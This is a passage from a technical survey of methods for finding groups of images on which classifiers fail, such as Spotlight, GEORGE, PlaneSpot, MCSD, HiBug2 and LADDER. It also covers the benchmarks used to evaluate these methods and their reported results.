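which is 1 at the centre μ and falls to 0 with distance, faster when τ is larger. The algorithm moves the centre and changes the radius to maximize the weighted average loss, Σkᵢℓᵢ / Σkᵢ, while keeping the total weight Σkᵢ above a minimum S. Without this minimum, the spotlight would shrink onto the single worst image. To find further regions, the algorithm reduces the losses of the images it has already covered and searches again.

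The minimum spotlight size is hard to choose. d'Eon and colleagues tried values from 0.1% to 10% of the data. They saw no common theme in the smallest spotlights, and the largest included too much. They settled on 2% for images, which is 200 images in a test set of 10,000. A blind spot with 30 images in that test set would be grouped with many other images and be hard to recognize.

The spotlights nonetheless revealed specific problems. On a model that predicts perceived gender from photographs of faces, separate spotlights contained faces in profile, young children, faces in shadow or partly hidden, Black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. On a model that rates Amazon reviews as positive or negative, one spotlight contained reviews in Spanish, which the model consistently classified as negative because it was trained only on English. The dataset had no label for language. Most of the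 reviews with the highest loss had the wrong star rating, so sorting errors by loss would have missed the Spanish reviews.

Because the method uses only the loss, a spotlight can group dogs misclassified as cats with cats misclassified as dogs. It can also include images from several classes, which helped on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. One spotlight gathered many kinds of tools, and another gathered many breeds of dog. In both, the model recognized the general category but could not tell the specific tools or breeds apart.

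Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, also started from the tested model's own embedding, but their method, GEORGE, clusters each true class separately. It first reduces the embedding to at most two dimensions, usually with UMAP, which mostly keeps neighbouring points together but preserves long distances less faithfully. It chooses the number of clusters by silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other one, and ranges from −1 to 1. Standard clustering tended to absorb small groups into large ones, so GEORGE splits the clusters further and keeps the pieces that are well separated.

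GEORGE found a useful division in a dataset of skin lesions that the model had to classify as benign or malignant. Nearly half of the benign images contain a brightly coloured patch, which makes them easy to classify. In 70% of runs, GEORGE also split the benign images without patches, and at least 77% of the images in one of the resulting clusters showed lesions that had needed a biopsy to diagnose, a fact not recorded in the class labels. The model scored 0.957 overall, where 1 means ranking every malignant lesion above every benign one, but only 0.875 when the benign lesions were those that had needed a biopsy.

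However, a method that clusters each class separately can't find a group that spans classes, and it needs enough images in each class. d'Eon and colleagues could not run GEORGE on ImageNet's validation set, which has only 50 images per class.

PlaneSpot, from *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery*, also clusters in very few dimensions. For each class, it uses scvis to reduce the tested model's embedding to two dimensions, adds the model's confidence in the true class as a third, and fits a Gaussian mixture. Because there are only three dimensions, the other two can't outweigh confidence the way a long embedding outweighed the loss when Domino's researchers appended it.

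PlaneSpot ranks its groups by error rate times number of errors. A group with 10 errors in 20 images scores 0.5 × 10 = 5, while one with 30 errors in 100 images scores 0.3 × 30 = 9 and comes first. This ranking favours common problems over rare ones with a higher error rate.

Flattening also has drawbacks. The researchers could see several blind spots known from earlier work on the map, but these formed tiny or oddly shaped clusters that a standard algorithm would probably miss. They suggest that a person could draw the boundaries instead. They also found that PlaneSpot and the methods they compared it with often merged two planted blind spots into one group.

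### What an embedding can separate

A classifier that has learned only colour might place white dogs among white cats in its embedding. This matters less when true labels are available, because an algorithm can then compare dogs only with other dogs, and such a classifier keeps white dogs and black dogs well apart. Sohoni and colleagues argue more generally that if two kinds of dog had exactly the same distribution in the embedding, the model would be equally accurate on both, since its prediction depends only on the embedding. A difference in accuracy between two kinds of image in one class therefore means that the model's embedding separates them at least partly.

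A model's own embedding may not separate a subgroup well enough for it to form a clear cluster. Sohoni and colleagues trained a model to tell whether a person in a photograph has blond hair, using CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces in which only 6% of the blond people are men. The model classified only 40% of the blond men correctly. In its own embedding, the best-matching cluster held about 88% of the blond men, but they made up only about 14% of the cluster, so an engineer who looked at a sample from it would see mostly women. When the researchers used BiT, an external embedding from a network trained on a much larger set of images, blond men made up 93% of the best cluster, though it held only 68% of them.

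BiT presumably represents whether a face is male or female more clearly than a network trained only to classify hair colour. On the other three datasets, though, GEORGE did better with the tested model's own embedding. Sohoni and colleagues suggest that this embedding held task-specific information that BiT's lacked.

*Domino*'s experiments help explain when each embedding works. With trained models, CLIP and BiT recovered planted groups about equally well, and both did much better than the tested model's own embedding. The gap nearly closed when the failure came from a misleading correlation, such as a lung-disease classifier that relies on chest tubes. Such a classifier has to represent chest tubes in some form, so its own embedding is a good place to look for them. A model that fails on a rare subtype it never learned to recognize may not represent that subtype distinctly in its embedding.

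An external embedding is limited by its training. CLIP, for example, learned from pictures and text on the web and is likely to represent X-rays poorly. *Domino* trained new embeddings for chest X-rays on about 90,000 images paired with radiologists' reports. Many organizations have no such collection of their own images paired with text.

Using a single embedding for a whole image is also limiting when the model detects objects. If a detector misses one of ten pedestrians because she is behind a parked car, an embedding of the full street scene may contain little information about her. Some researchers instead cluster embeddings of individual objects, and *GH-ESD* uses a vision-language model to link each suspected failure to a region of the image.

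### Errors with a common cause

Images can look alike and still be wrong for different reasons. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings*, therefore group test images by which training images affected the model's predictions on them. They use influence functions, which estimate how the loss on a test example z would change if one removed a training example z′ and retrained the model:

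I(z′, z) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss, which describes how the loss on z responds to small changes in the model's parameters, and H describes how sharply the loss curves. Computing the influence for every pair of training and test images would give each test image as many numbers as there are training images. Wang and colleagues compress these into an influence embedding μ(z), typically of 100 numbers. The dot product μ(z′)·μ(z) approximates the influence. They then run k-means on the embeddings, which assigns each one to the nearest of k centres.

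The calculation is easiest to follow when only the last layer of the network counts. Two test examples then tend to fall in the same group when

(y − p)·(y′ − p′) × x·x′

is large. In this expression x and x′ are the examples' ordinary embeddings, y and y′ their true labels written as ones and zeros, and p and p′ the model's predicted probabilities. Take two white dogs that the model calls cats with a confidence of 0.95. Listing "cat" before "dog", y − p is (−0.95, 0.95) for both, and the first factor is about 1.8. For a white cat that the model correctly labels with the same confidence, y − p is (0.05, −0.05), and the first factor between this cat and either dog is about −0.1. Even if all three images had the same ordinary embedding, the dogs would be drawn together and the cat would not. The errors enter through the formula itself, so there is no γ to tune.

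Wang and colleagues applied this method to a standard ImageNet classifier with 69% accuracy. They asked for groups of at least 25 images with at most 40% accuracy, and got 25 groups containing 954 images in total. One group contained both vine snakes and analogue clocks, which a method that groups images by general appearance would be unlikely to put together. The training images that most harmed the group's predictions came from various classes, but all showed a clock hand, which resembles a thin snake. The method returns only the images, so the engineer has to work out what they have in common.

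In a more controlled test, the researchers added a mark to every training X-ray of one age group so that the model would learn to rely on the mark. They tried three kinds of mark. Each time, the worst group consisted of unmarked test images from that age group, and about 80% of the most harmful training images carried the mark. The method needs access to the model's parameters and training data, so it would not work on a model that an engineer can only query, whereas Domino needs only the model's predictions.

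### Compact groups and predicted concepts

None of the methods so far directly maximizes the coherence of a group. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, proposes a way to do so without assuming that groups are round. Its algorithm, MCSD, embeds the images with a pretrained network and links each one to its k nearest neighbours. With qᵢⱼ = 1 if image j is among the nearest neighbours of image i, and 0 otherwise, the manifold compactness of a group S is

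MC(S) = (1/|S|) Σ qᵢⱼ, summed over all i and j in S.

This score is the average number of a member's k nearest neighbours that also belong to the group. If k is 10 and, on average, eight of a member's ten nearest neighbours are in the group, the score is 8. For errors scattered at random, it would be close to 0. A long, curved group can score well because each member only needs to be close to other members, not to a common centre.

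MCSD gives each of the n images a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and maximizes

Σᵢ wᵢℓᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ,

where the weights may add up to at most a chosen share of n. The first sum rewards high loss and the second rewards compactness, with λ setting the balance. As with Spotlight, the user chooses the size of the group and removes it before searching for the next.

MCSD also works for object detection because it needs only a loss for each image. The researchers tested it with a detector on BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes. The detector's average precision (higher is better) was 71.4% for pedestrians and 69.2% for traffic lights, but only 53.8% and 57.3% on the groups that MCSD returned. The sampled images in both groups were all taken at night. The images with the highest individual losses showed no clear pattern.

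The researchers also propose compactness as a measure for comparing methods when the true groups are unknown. MCSD has the highest compactness in all their comparisons, but this is weak evidence that it is better, since it is designed to maximize compactness. Its higher recovery of planted groups on an existing benchmark is stronger evidence. Compactness also depends on the dataset. Successive frames of a video are nearly identical and therefore one another's nearest neighbours, so a group of them would score highly even if they had only the video in common.

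*CB-SLICE* (2026) replaces the embedding with a list of named concepts. It works on concept bottleneck models, which first predict whether an image shows each concept, such as "lake" or "medium size", and then predict the class from those concepts alone. For each class, the method keeps the concepts whose values most affect the predictions on misclassified images. It then fits a Gaussian mixture to those images, using the model's scores for the selected concepts as coordinates. Two extra terms favor groups whose images have the same true concept values and the same predicted ones.

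The researchers tested it on Waterbirds, a dataset in which most land birds appear against land and most water birds against water, so models tend to fail on the exceptions. Among the ten most typical members of the best-matching groups, 78–83% belonged to the known failing groups, compared with 62–72% for Domino on the same models. Another group contained land birds that the model misclassified as water birds after wrongly predicting "medium size". About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data are water birds. The model classified roughly 80% of the land birds on water correctly, so the background alone did not explain its errors.

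This gives an engineer a more precise diagnosis than a set of images alone, but someone must supply the concepts and train a model that uses them. If no concept describes umbrellas, the embedding has no coordinate for them, and errors caused by umbrellas will be spread among other groups or grouped for some other reason.

### Dogs and military vehicles

Most of these methods were developed on large, varied public datasets. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at TNO, a Dutch research organization, tested a method inspired by Domino first on photographs of dogs and then on military images.

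Their method starts from a CLIP-style embedding. The main object tends to dominate such embeddings, so photographs of 93 dog breeds would mostly cluster by breed. To bring out the surroundings, the researchers subtracted the average embedding of each class from the embeddings of its images. This treats an embedding as roughly the sum of a part for the object and a part for its surroundings. If huskies appear in many settings, their average contains the husky and a blend of settings, so subtracting it leaves mainly what is unusual about each picture's setting.

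The researchers then used UMAP to reduce the result to 10 dimensions and clustered it with HDBSCAN, which finds dense regions of any shape, determines the number of groups and leaves points in sparse regions ungrouped. Unlike Domino's mixture model, the clustering does not use the model's predictions, so it can't produce a low-accuracy group simply by picking out errors.

The subtraction worked as intended on 887 test images of dogs, which the classifier labeled with 90% accuracy. The silhouette score with breeds as the groups fell from 0.64 to −0.13, so the embedding no longer grouped the images by breed. The method found nine groups, including dogs in snow, dogs lying on furniture and dogs at shows. Accuracy was lowest, at 71%, in a group of 14 images with cluttered backgrounds and blur or low resolution. The classifier made only four errors in that group, so chance might explain the low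 accuracy.

The other 469 images, or 53%, were in no group. Judging from the accuracies Alblas and colleagues report, these images account for about half of the classifier's errors. An engineer who read only the nine descriptions would not know this, so the results should include the share of errors left ungrouped. If that share is high, a less strict density setting or another clustering algorithm may help. But some errors may have nothing in common, and forcing them into groups would produce misleading groups.

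The researchers next deliberately caused failures by applying one of five changes to each test image: simulated rain, simulated snow, motion blur, a blacked-out section or black bars. Accuracy fell to 38%. The method now sorted every image into one of three groups. The first combined rain and snow, the second combined motion blur and blacked-out sections, and the third contained almost all the images with black bars. The method had detected a systematic problem, but an engineer who thought the first group was about snow might collect snowy images and leave the problem with rain unfixed.

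Merging is harder to notice when nobody knows the true causes. One sign here was an automatic description of a merged group that included both "cropped" and "blur", which are different problems. A practitioner can look at images from all parts of a group, not only its centre, and cluster each large group again to see whether it splits. The silhouette score did not reveal the merging. It rose from 0.67 for the nine groups of ordinary images to 0.87 for the three merged ones, because it is higher when groups are tight and far apart, regardless of what they contain.

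The military test used 289 vehicle images cropped from three public videos from Ukraine. The silhouette score was again high, at 0.83, but the groups mostly followed the videos. The classifier was only 44% accurate on one group of 57 images, almost all from the second video, which was of poor quality. The group's description listed "silhouette, color, angle, background, lighting" but not the poor quality. The engineers could have learned more from the file names, since accuracy was 45% on the second video and above 80% on the other two.

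Alblas and colleagues point out that this is partly what the method should do, since it looks for surroundings and each video has its own. But when weather, camera and location change together from one video to the next, it is impossible to tell from a group which of them causes the errors. Adding two larger collections of military images did not solve the problem. The method found 22 groups, most of which came from a single collection, and many descriptions repeated the same terms, such as "low resolution" and "occluded".

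The simplest check for this fault is to count how many images in each group come from each source. Two other checks can warn of it before any clustering. The researchers plotted the distances between all pairs of images and saw three peaks for the Ukrainian footage, which they attribute to the three videos, but a single broad peak for the dogs. They also found that capturing 90% of the variation took only 30 principal components for the Ukrainian footage and 140 for the dogs. The smaller number of Ukrainian images could explain some of that difference, but the combined military set needed only 99 components despite having more than twice as many images as the dog set.

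The subtraction can also fail. If a type of vehicle appears only in snow, its class average includes the snow, so subtracting it removes a condition that an engineer might want to find. Comparing the silhouette score, with vehicle classes as the groups, before and after the subtraction shows whether the class has been removed. When the researchers did this for the Ukrainian footage, the score hardly changed, and two groups from the first video seemed to differ only in the type of vehicle. The researchers suggest subtracting the average of each video instead, which might bring out differences within a video, such as a vehicle half hidden by trees.

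## How much the grouping methods recover when the failures are known

An engineer who runs one of these methods on an ordinary model gets a list of groups but can't tell how many blind spots it leaves out, and neither can a researcher comparing methods. Suppose a method returns ten groups and four of them match failures known from earlier work. The other six may be false alarms or previously unnoticed blind spots, and the model may have more that the method missed. Counting the false alarms and missed blind spots requires a complete list of the model's blind spots. Nobody can compile one for a model trained on photographs, because they would have to check its accuracy on every describable set of images.

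Researchers get around this by training a model to do badly on a kind of image they have chosen. They then run a grouping method on the model and compare the groups it finds with that kind of image.

### Domino's benchmark

Along with its method, *Domino* introduced a way of producing such tests in bulk from datasets with detailed annotations. The researchers surveyed published failures and planted three kinds of slice:

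- A rare slice is a subclass that makes up only 1–10% of its class. It hardly affects the training loss, so the network may never learn it.
- A correlation slice consists of the exceptions to a pattern, such as patients with a collapsed lung but no chest tube, when most collapsed lungs in the data come with one.
- A noisy-label slice is a subclass in which 1–30% of the labels are wrong.

They trained a separate network for each test and kept the test only if accuracy was at least ten percentage points lower on the planted slice than elsewhere. This left 1,235 tests, of which 984 used photographs, 221 used chest X-rays and 30 used recordings of brain activity. The main score, precision-at-10, is the share of the best-matching group's ten most typical members that belong to the planted slice.

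Domino identified the planted slice in 36% of the tests, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, but it still missed the slice in most tests. The Domino paper warns that such a tool could give practitioners a false sense of security.

Some of the misses may be unfair, because a trained network can have blind spots that nobody planted, and a method that returns one of those gets no credit. The researchers therefore also simulated models by drawing predictions at random, so that errors outside the slice had no pattern to find. For photographs, they set accuracy to 40% inside the slice and 75% outside it. Scores were often higher on these simulated models, partly because the other errors had no pattern and partly because the planted failures were more severe.

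Rare slices were generally the hardest to recover. On correlation slices in photographs, Domino's mixture model did worse than a baseline that only sorts images by true and predicted label. This makes sense when the correlation is strong. If a network relies on chest tubes to detect collapsed lungs, most of the cases it misses will be those without a tube, so the missed cases are already close to the planted slice. An engineer should look through the groups this baseline produces before trying a more elaborate method.

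A method can get a perfect precision-at-10 score by returning ten images from a slice of 500, even if its other groups are meaningless.

### SpotCheck

In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues introduce SpotCheck, which they built to measure what precision-at-10 leaves out. A program draws images that may contain a square, a rectangle, a circle or some text. The objects can be blue or orange, solid or striped, and normal-sized or small, and the background can change. Six to eight of these features vary in each dataset. A network learns to detect whether an image contains a square.

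Each planted blind spot was a combination of five to seven feature values, such as a small orange square with a striped circle on a grey background. The researchers mislabeled every training image that fit the combination and labeled the rest correctly. The trained networks were about 99% accurate outside the planted regions and close to 0% accurate inside them. This rules out other sizable blind spots, so the list of true ones is complete.

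The scoring starts with how pure each group is. For a returned group G and a true blind spot B,

precision(G, B) = |G ∩ B| / |G|.

G belongs to B if its precision is at least 0.8. The recall of B is the share of its images found in all the groups that belong to it, taken together, and the method covers B if the recall is at least 0.8. The researchers pool the groups because a person who sees "zebras with people" and "zebras without people" can work out that the problem is zebras. Two rates then summarize the result:

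- discovery rate = blind spots covered / all true blind spots
- false discovery rate = groups that belong to no blind spot / groups counted

For example, suppose a model has a blind spot A with 100 test images and a blind spot B with 50. A method returns three groups that do not overlap, in this order:

| Group | Images | From A | From B | Highest precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 57 | 0 | 0.95 |
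| 2 | 50 | 0 | 35 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 40 | 34 | 0 | 0.85 |

Groups 1 and 3 belong to A and contain 91 of its 100 images, so the method covers A. Group 2 is not pure enough to belong to B, so B has a recall of zero even though the group contains 35 of B's 50 images. The discovery rate is 1/2 and the false discovery rate is 1/3.

The false discovery rate can understate a method's errors, because Plumb and colleagues count groups only as far down the list as they need to reach the discovery rate, and they leave out models on which the method covered nothing. If group 2 had come last, the false discovery rate would have been zero.

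A method can also score lower because it divides the failures differently. Suppose a model fails on every image that has a circle or a grey background. One person might list the blind spots as "circles" and "grey without a circle", and another as "grey" and "circles on white". Both lists cover the same images, but if each feature is present in half the images, independently of the other, a method that returned the second list would have a discovery rate of zero against the first. SpotCheck avoids this by planting only combinations of blind spots that cannot be regrouped in this way, but blind spots in real data may not have this property. *GH-ESD* notes that found and true slices often split or merge, so recall depends on the matching rule, and that earlier work has mostly reported precision on the top few images instead.

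### From drawn shapes to photographs

The researchers tested four methods (PlaneSpot, Spotlight, Domino and Barlow) on 100 models with one to three blind spots each. They allowed each method ten groups. Barlow divides an embedding with a decision tree.

They then repeated the experiment on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects. The models had to detect animals, vehicles or furniture, and the planted blind spots were kinds of image such as "zebras" or "elephants with people". Training on wrong labels did not always create the intended blind spots, so the researchers kept only the 65 of 90 models that missed the target much more often inside every planted blind spot than outside. They also lowered both thresholds from 0.8 to 0.5 because recovery is harder on real images.

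| Method | Discovery rate, shapes | False discovery rate, shapes | Discovery rate, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

Every method did much worse on photographs, even with easier thresholds. In the worked example above, lowering the thresholds to 0.5 would raise the discovery rate from 1/2 to 1 without changing the groups. The fall from 0.88 to 0.48 therefore understates how much harder the photographs were. There is no false discovery rate for COCO, because those models may have natural blind spots that nobody has listed.

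Domino and Spotlight ranked in opposite order on the shapes and on COCO, and the embedding seems to be part of the reason. Domino used CLIP's embedding, and CLIP's training pictures look more like COCO than like drawn squares. With the tested model's own embedding instead, Domino's discovery rate on the shapes rose from 0.64 to 0.80.

PlaneSpot's first place deserves some caution because the same researchers designed both the method and the test. In a smaller experiment with planted failures on types of bird in Open Images, PlaneSpot again came first, but narrowly. It scored 0.61, against 0.57 for Domino and 0.56 for Spotlight, with standard errors of about 0.05.

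### What makes a blind spot hard to recover

Every method did worse on models with more blind spots. On the shapes, discovery rates fell and false discovery rates rose as the number of blind spots went from one to three. Most earlier evaluations had planted only one, so they probably made the methods look better than they are. Plumb and colleagues also cite experiments in which techniques that fixed one blind spot often made others worse, so missing one of several can do harm.

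Narrow blind spots were harder to find for every method except Spotlight. In SpotCheck, each feature takes one of two values with equal probability, so each extra condition roughly halves the number of images that fit a blind spot. A blind spot with seven conditions has about a quarter as many images as one with five.

On COCO these two effects were hard to separate, because models were less likely to learn a narrow blind spot when the researchers planted several. The researchers therefore trained more sets of models that varied only one of the two factors, and both trends held. Domino did better than PlaneSpot when there was a single broad blind spot, but worse when there were several.

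All four methods were also less likely to find a blind spot if its definition included whether the square was above or below the middle of the image. This may be because embeddings capture what is in an image better than where it is, which would make it harder to discover, for example, that a detector misses pedestrians at the edge of the frame.

Each method's settings also had large effects. Spotlight's average discovery rate was 0.88 when the smallest allowed group was 1% or 2% of the data, but 0.49 at 0.5% and 0.48 at 4%. PlaneSpot's was 0.57 when it ignored the model's confidence and 0.95 when it gave confidence a small weight. Plumb and colleagues could choose good settings because they knew the true blind spots of 20 practice models, information an engineer with an ordinary model doesn't have. Spotlight's 1% and 2% settings had the same average but performed very differently on broad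 and narrow blind spots, so one setting may not suit all the failures in a single model.

Researchers have since proposed ways to choose settings without knowing the true failures. *CB-SLICE* increases the number of groups until the method's training loss stops improving. On images of handwritten digits, the loss stopped improving at five to ten groups, the same range in which the method's scores for recovering the planted slices levelled off. This result is encouraging but comes from a single dataset.

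### Separate blind spots in one group

Many of the grouping methods' failures on SpotCheck came from merging separate blind spots into one group. If a group has 50 images from blind spot A and 50 from blind spot B, the model is wrong on every image in it, but the group's precision is only 0.5 for each blind spot, so neither counts as found.

For each blind spot that a method failed to cover, Plumb and colleagues checked where the method had placed its images. The share in groups that merged several blind spots averaged 57% for PlaneSpot, 39% for Barlow, 36% for Domino and 33% for Spotlight. Most of PlaneSpot's other missed images were in groups diluted with images from outside any blind spot. Only Spotlight often left images out of its groups altogether (13%).

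The researchers checked whether the embedding had caused the merging by placing the two blind spots on top of each other. They looked at PlaneSpot's two-dimensional maps for the ten models with the worst merging. In eight of the maps, a person could easily see the blind spots as separate clusters, so the clustering algorithm had merged them.

The COCO scores partly hide merging. At a precision threshold of 0.5, an even mixture of two blind spots belongs to both of them.

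### Failures made with wrong labels

Natural blind spots rarely arise because every training image of some kind has the wrong label. Plumb and colleagues acknowledged this and tried other ways to plant failures in 50 of their models. Flipping the labels of half the images in each region produced the intended blind spots in 36 models, and flipping 30% did so in only five. Leaving the images out of training, as Lakkaraju and colleagues did with their white and brown dogs, produced the intended blind spots in none of the models, because the networks still classified the missing combinations of shapes correctly.

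Wrong labels probably make the test easier for some methods. A network has to recognize the combination of small orange squares and striped circles to get only those images wrong, so its embedding is likely to separate those images from the rest. This would give PlaneSpot and Spotlight, which use that embedding, an advantage they would not have with failures on rare subtypes.

The researchers reply that the trends they found with shapes also held on photographs, which is good evidence that the trends don't depend on simple drawings. But they used wrong labels to create the failures in the photographs, as they had with the shapes. The agreement is therefore little evidence about whether the trends hold for failures with other causes, a question the researchers leave open.

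Planted failures are also limited to features that somebody has recorded. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes failures caused by properties of the image signal that clinical records leave out. Networks learn embeddings that discard this variation, so clustering the embeddings may not reveal the affected images, and a benchmark built from the records would not test for these failures.

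### Newer comparisons

Later researchers have reused both benchmarks, usually to show that a new method does better. Wang and colleagues report that clustering by influence beat earlier methods on both, although their version of SpotCheck had only four varying features.

*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* compares four methods on 886 publicly available tests from Domino's benchmark. The figures are precision-at-10, in per cent:

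| Method | Rare | Correlation | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCSD | 61.1 | 47.4 | 60.6 |
| Domino | 52.5 | 36.2 | 51.7 |
| Spotlight | 28.7 | 32.3 | 43.2 |
| PlaneSpot | 18.1 | 26.1 | 29.4 |

PlaneSpot came first on SpotCheck but last here. Two differences may explain this. The main experiments used CLIP embeddings, whereas PlaneSpot was designed to use embeddings from the model being tested. Each test also scored a single slice by its most typical images, which gives no credit for covering several blind spots fully. An engineer choosing a method should therefore check which embedding and score produced a ranking before relying on it.

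Domino did best on rare slices in this comparison, although rare slices had generally been the hardest in the original experiments. The choice of tests may have contributed to this difference. The researchers found that the models were more accurate than average on some of the planted slices, so they scored only the worst slice in each test. Older scores on this benchmark may be too low because they penalized methods for ignoring slices on which the model did well, which is not a mistake.

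The scores also fall when they cover more than the top of the list. Domino's precision on noisy-label slices was 51.7% for the top ten images, but its average precision, which covers the whole ranking, was 31.3%.

*CB-SLICE* uses four datasets, each with two known failing slices. On ordinary networks, Domino's precision-at-10 ranged from 0.44 to 0.75, GEORGE's from 0.33 to 0.64, and Spotlight's from 0 to 0.25. The CB-SLICE method scored 0.78 to 1.00, but only on models trained with annotated concepts.

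The researchers also measured how much of each whole group came from the slice it matched. On Waterbirds, a set of bird images, about half of the ten most typical images in Domino's best-matching groups belonged to the failing slices, but only 5% of all the images in those groups did. This may be partly because the researchers chose the number of groups by silhouette score. If that produced too few groups, each would be large and mixed. An engineer who looked at the ten images might correctly guess that the model fails on land birds over water, then collect the rest of the group as examples and find that nearly all of them show something else.

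## Describing failure groups with language models

An engineer has to work out what the images in a failure group have in common before collecting similar ones or adding a condition to a test plan. Looking through hundreds of groups takes a long time, and two people may interpret the same group differently. Researchers therefore use vision-language models, which relate images and text, and large language models to write failure hypotheses. A failure hypothesis describes where a model underperforms (for example, "the detector misses bicycles behind people"), and an engineer can test it on new data.

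*HiBug2* distinguishes two approaches. In slice-then-tag, an algorithm groups the errors, and a person or a model then describes each group. In tag-then-slice, a model labels all the images with attributes such as "snow" or "sitting", and an algorithm then looks for combinations of attributes with many errors.

### Grouping first or tagging first

Domino first groups examples, then compares each group with a set of candidate phrases in CLIP's embedding space and returns the closest phrases. The groups don't depend on a list of attributes, so they can capture a property that nobody thought to tag.

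However, some phrase is always the closest to a group of images, even when the images have nothing in common. *HiBug2* cites generated descriptions such as "a photo of skiing at sandal". Other descriptions are accurate but too vague to act on, such as "van" and "delivery", which Domino produced for a photograph of a van. Descriptions of different groups can also overlap, as they did for the military images that Alblas and colleagues clustered.

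One cause is that images close together in an embedding may share few features that a person would name. In *PRIME*, Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2023) checked this on face and bird datasets with annotated attributes. They found that some images with many attributes in common were far apart, while some neighbours shared none.

A description can also fit the images but miss the cause of the errors. *CB-SLICE* criticizes separate language models for this reason, since they have no access to how the tested model reached its predictions. In one of its examples, a classifier got a group of photographs of women wrong, and two methods gave explanations that would not help an engineer decide what images to collect. Domino's description attributed the errors to "man". Bias-to-Text, which extracts keywords from captions of misclassified images, attributed them to "native".

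PRIME tags first. A pretrained tagging model lists what is in each image, and the algorithm then tries every set of up to four tags within each class. It keeps a set of tags if

- enough images have all the tags,
- the model's accuracy on those images is well below its accuracy on the class, and
- removing any one tag gives a group on which the model is clearly more accurate.

The third condition removes redundant words. In one example, a classifier was right on 86% of ape images but only 42% of those tagged "black", "hang" and "branch". Accuracy was higher on images with just one or two of these tags. On 88,400 images of 17 kinds of animal, the search took under five minutes and found 132 failure modes, each with at least 30 images and an accuracy drop of at least 30 percentage points.

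Each group now has a description from the start, but only in the tagger's vocabulary. A set of tags also omits how things relate. The tags "bicycle", "person" and "occluded" fit both a bicycle hidden by a person and a person hidden by a bicycle. The number of combinations is also a problem, because 100 tags can form about 4.1 million sets of up to four.

### HiBug2's search through combinations

HiBug2 also tags first, but it uses GPT, OpenAI's language model, to choose attributes suited to the task. GPT compares pairs of images and suggests what might make the task difficult. The attributes cover the main object, the background and the image as a whole. Each has a fixed list of values, such as "sitting" and "lying down" for pose, and GPT chooses the values that fit each image. Tagging 10,000 images takes about half an hour with 50 queries running in parallel.

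If there are n attributes with at most m values each, the number of possible combinations is at most

Σᵢ C(n, i) · mⁱ, for i from 1 to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i attributes. With 30 attributes of four values each, there are about 260,000 combinations of three attributes and 7 million of four.

HiBug2 skips most combinations of attributes because adding a condition can never increase the number of matching images. If only eight images show white, sitting bears, no narrower description can match more than eight. The search therefore starts with single attributes, discards any combination with fewer than ten images, and builds larger combinations only from those that remain. This was about 115 times faster than trying every combination of three attributes, and 510 times faster for four. Accuracy can't guide the search this way because it can rise or fall when a condition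 is added. A final step removes combinations on which the model does better than on a broader one.

HiBug2 was applied to models that classify five kinds of bear, including teddy bears. A combination of three attributes counted as an error slice if accuracy on it was more than 20 percentage points below average. ResNet18, a standard image classifier, had 1,086 such slices, and BLIP, a vision-language model, had 384. Some of these were informative. For example, BLIP tended to mistake black bears for sloth bears when the picture contained something man-made, such as a zoo fence. Four detectors of cars and pedestrians had between 2,014 and 4,808 slices each, far more than an engineer could examine.

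The researchers concluded that these slices are not distinct bugs, since many reflect the same weakness. When they trained ResNet18 further on 20 images of white, sitting teddy bears, accuracy on that slice rose from 50% to 87.5%. Accuracy also rose slightly, from 84.0% to 86.2%, on slices that shared one of the two attributes, but fell from 82.9% to 79.1% on the rest.

Others may be due to chance, since a slice can contain as few as ten images. An engineer should treat the list as unconfirmed and check the larger slices first.

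The list can still help choose training data. Adding 500 images that matched the worst slices raised ResNet18's accuracy on separate test images from 78.0% to 83.9%, compared with 81.7% after adding 500 random images.

HiBug2 did less well when other researchers tested whether it could recover known failures. In *CB-SLICE*, its precision-at-10 on ordinary networks ranged from 0.25 to 0.60 across four datasets. It beat Domino on one dataset, roughly matched it on another and did worse on two, so tagging first does not guarantee better groups.

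### LADDER's comparison of right and wrong cases

Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, start from the difference between a model's successes and its failures. They first learn a mapping π from the tested model's own embedding to one that images and text share. For each class, they then subtract the average of the misclassified images from the average of the correctly classified ones:

Δ = mean of π(x) over correct images − mean of π(x) over misclassified images.

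The subtraction cancels what the two sets have in common. Suppose an embedding has two coordinates, one for a collapsed lung and one for a chest tube. The correctly classified X-rays average (0.9, 0.8) and the misclassified ones average (0.9, 0.1), so Δ is (0, 0.7). A sentence that mentions only a collapsed lung, embedded at (1, 0), has a dot product of 0 with Δ. A sentence that also mentions a tube, embedded at (0.7, 0.7), has a dot product of 0.49 and ranks higher.

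LADDER searches image captions or radiology reports for the 100 or 200 sentences that best match Δ. GPT-4o reads these sentences, without seeing any images, and proposes attributes that the model may rely on. It also writes several test sentences for each attribute. LADDER averages their embeddings and scores every image in the class by its similarity to the average. It treats images with low scores as lacking the attribute, and they form an error slice if their error rate is at least 10 percentage points above that of the class.

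A sentence can express relations that a list of tags cannot. In an artificial dataset, one class always had a yellow box to the left of a red box, and LADDER correctly identified the classifier's reliance on this arrangement. The language model can also read records instead of captions. For a breast-cancer classifier, it found a 19.5-point accuracy gap between patients aged 70 or over and the rest. It also found a 10-point gap between two settings for converting a file's pixel values into brightness. A caption would be unlikely to mention these settings.

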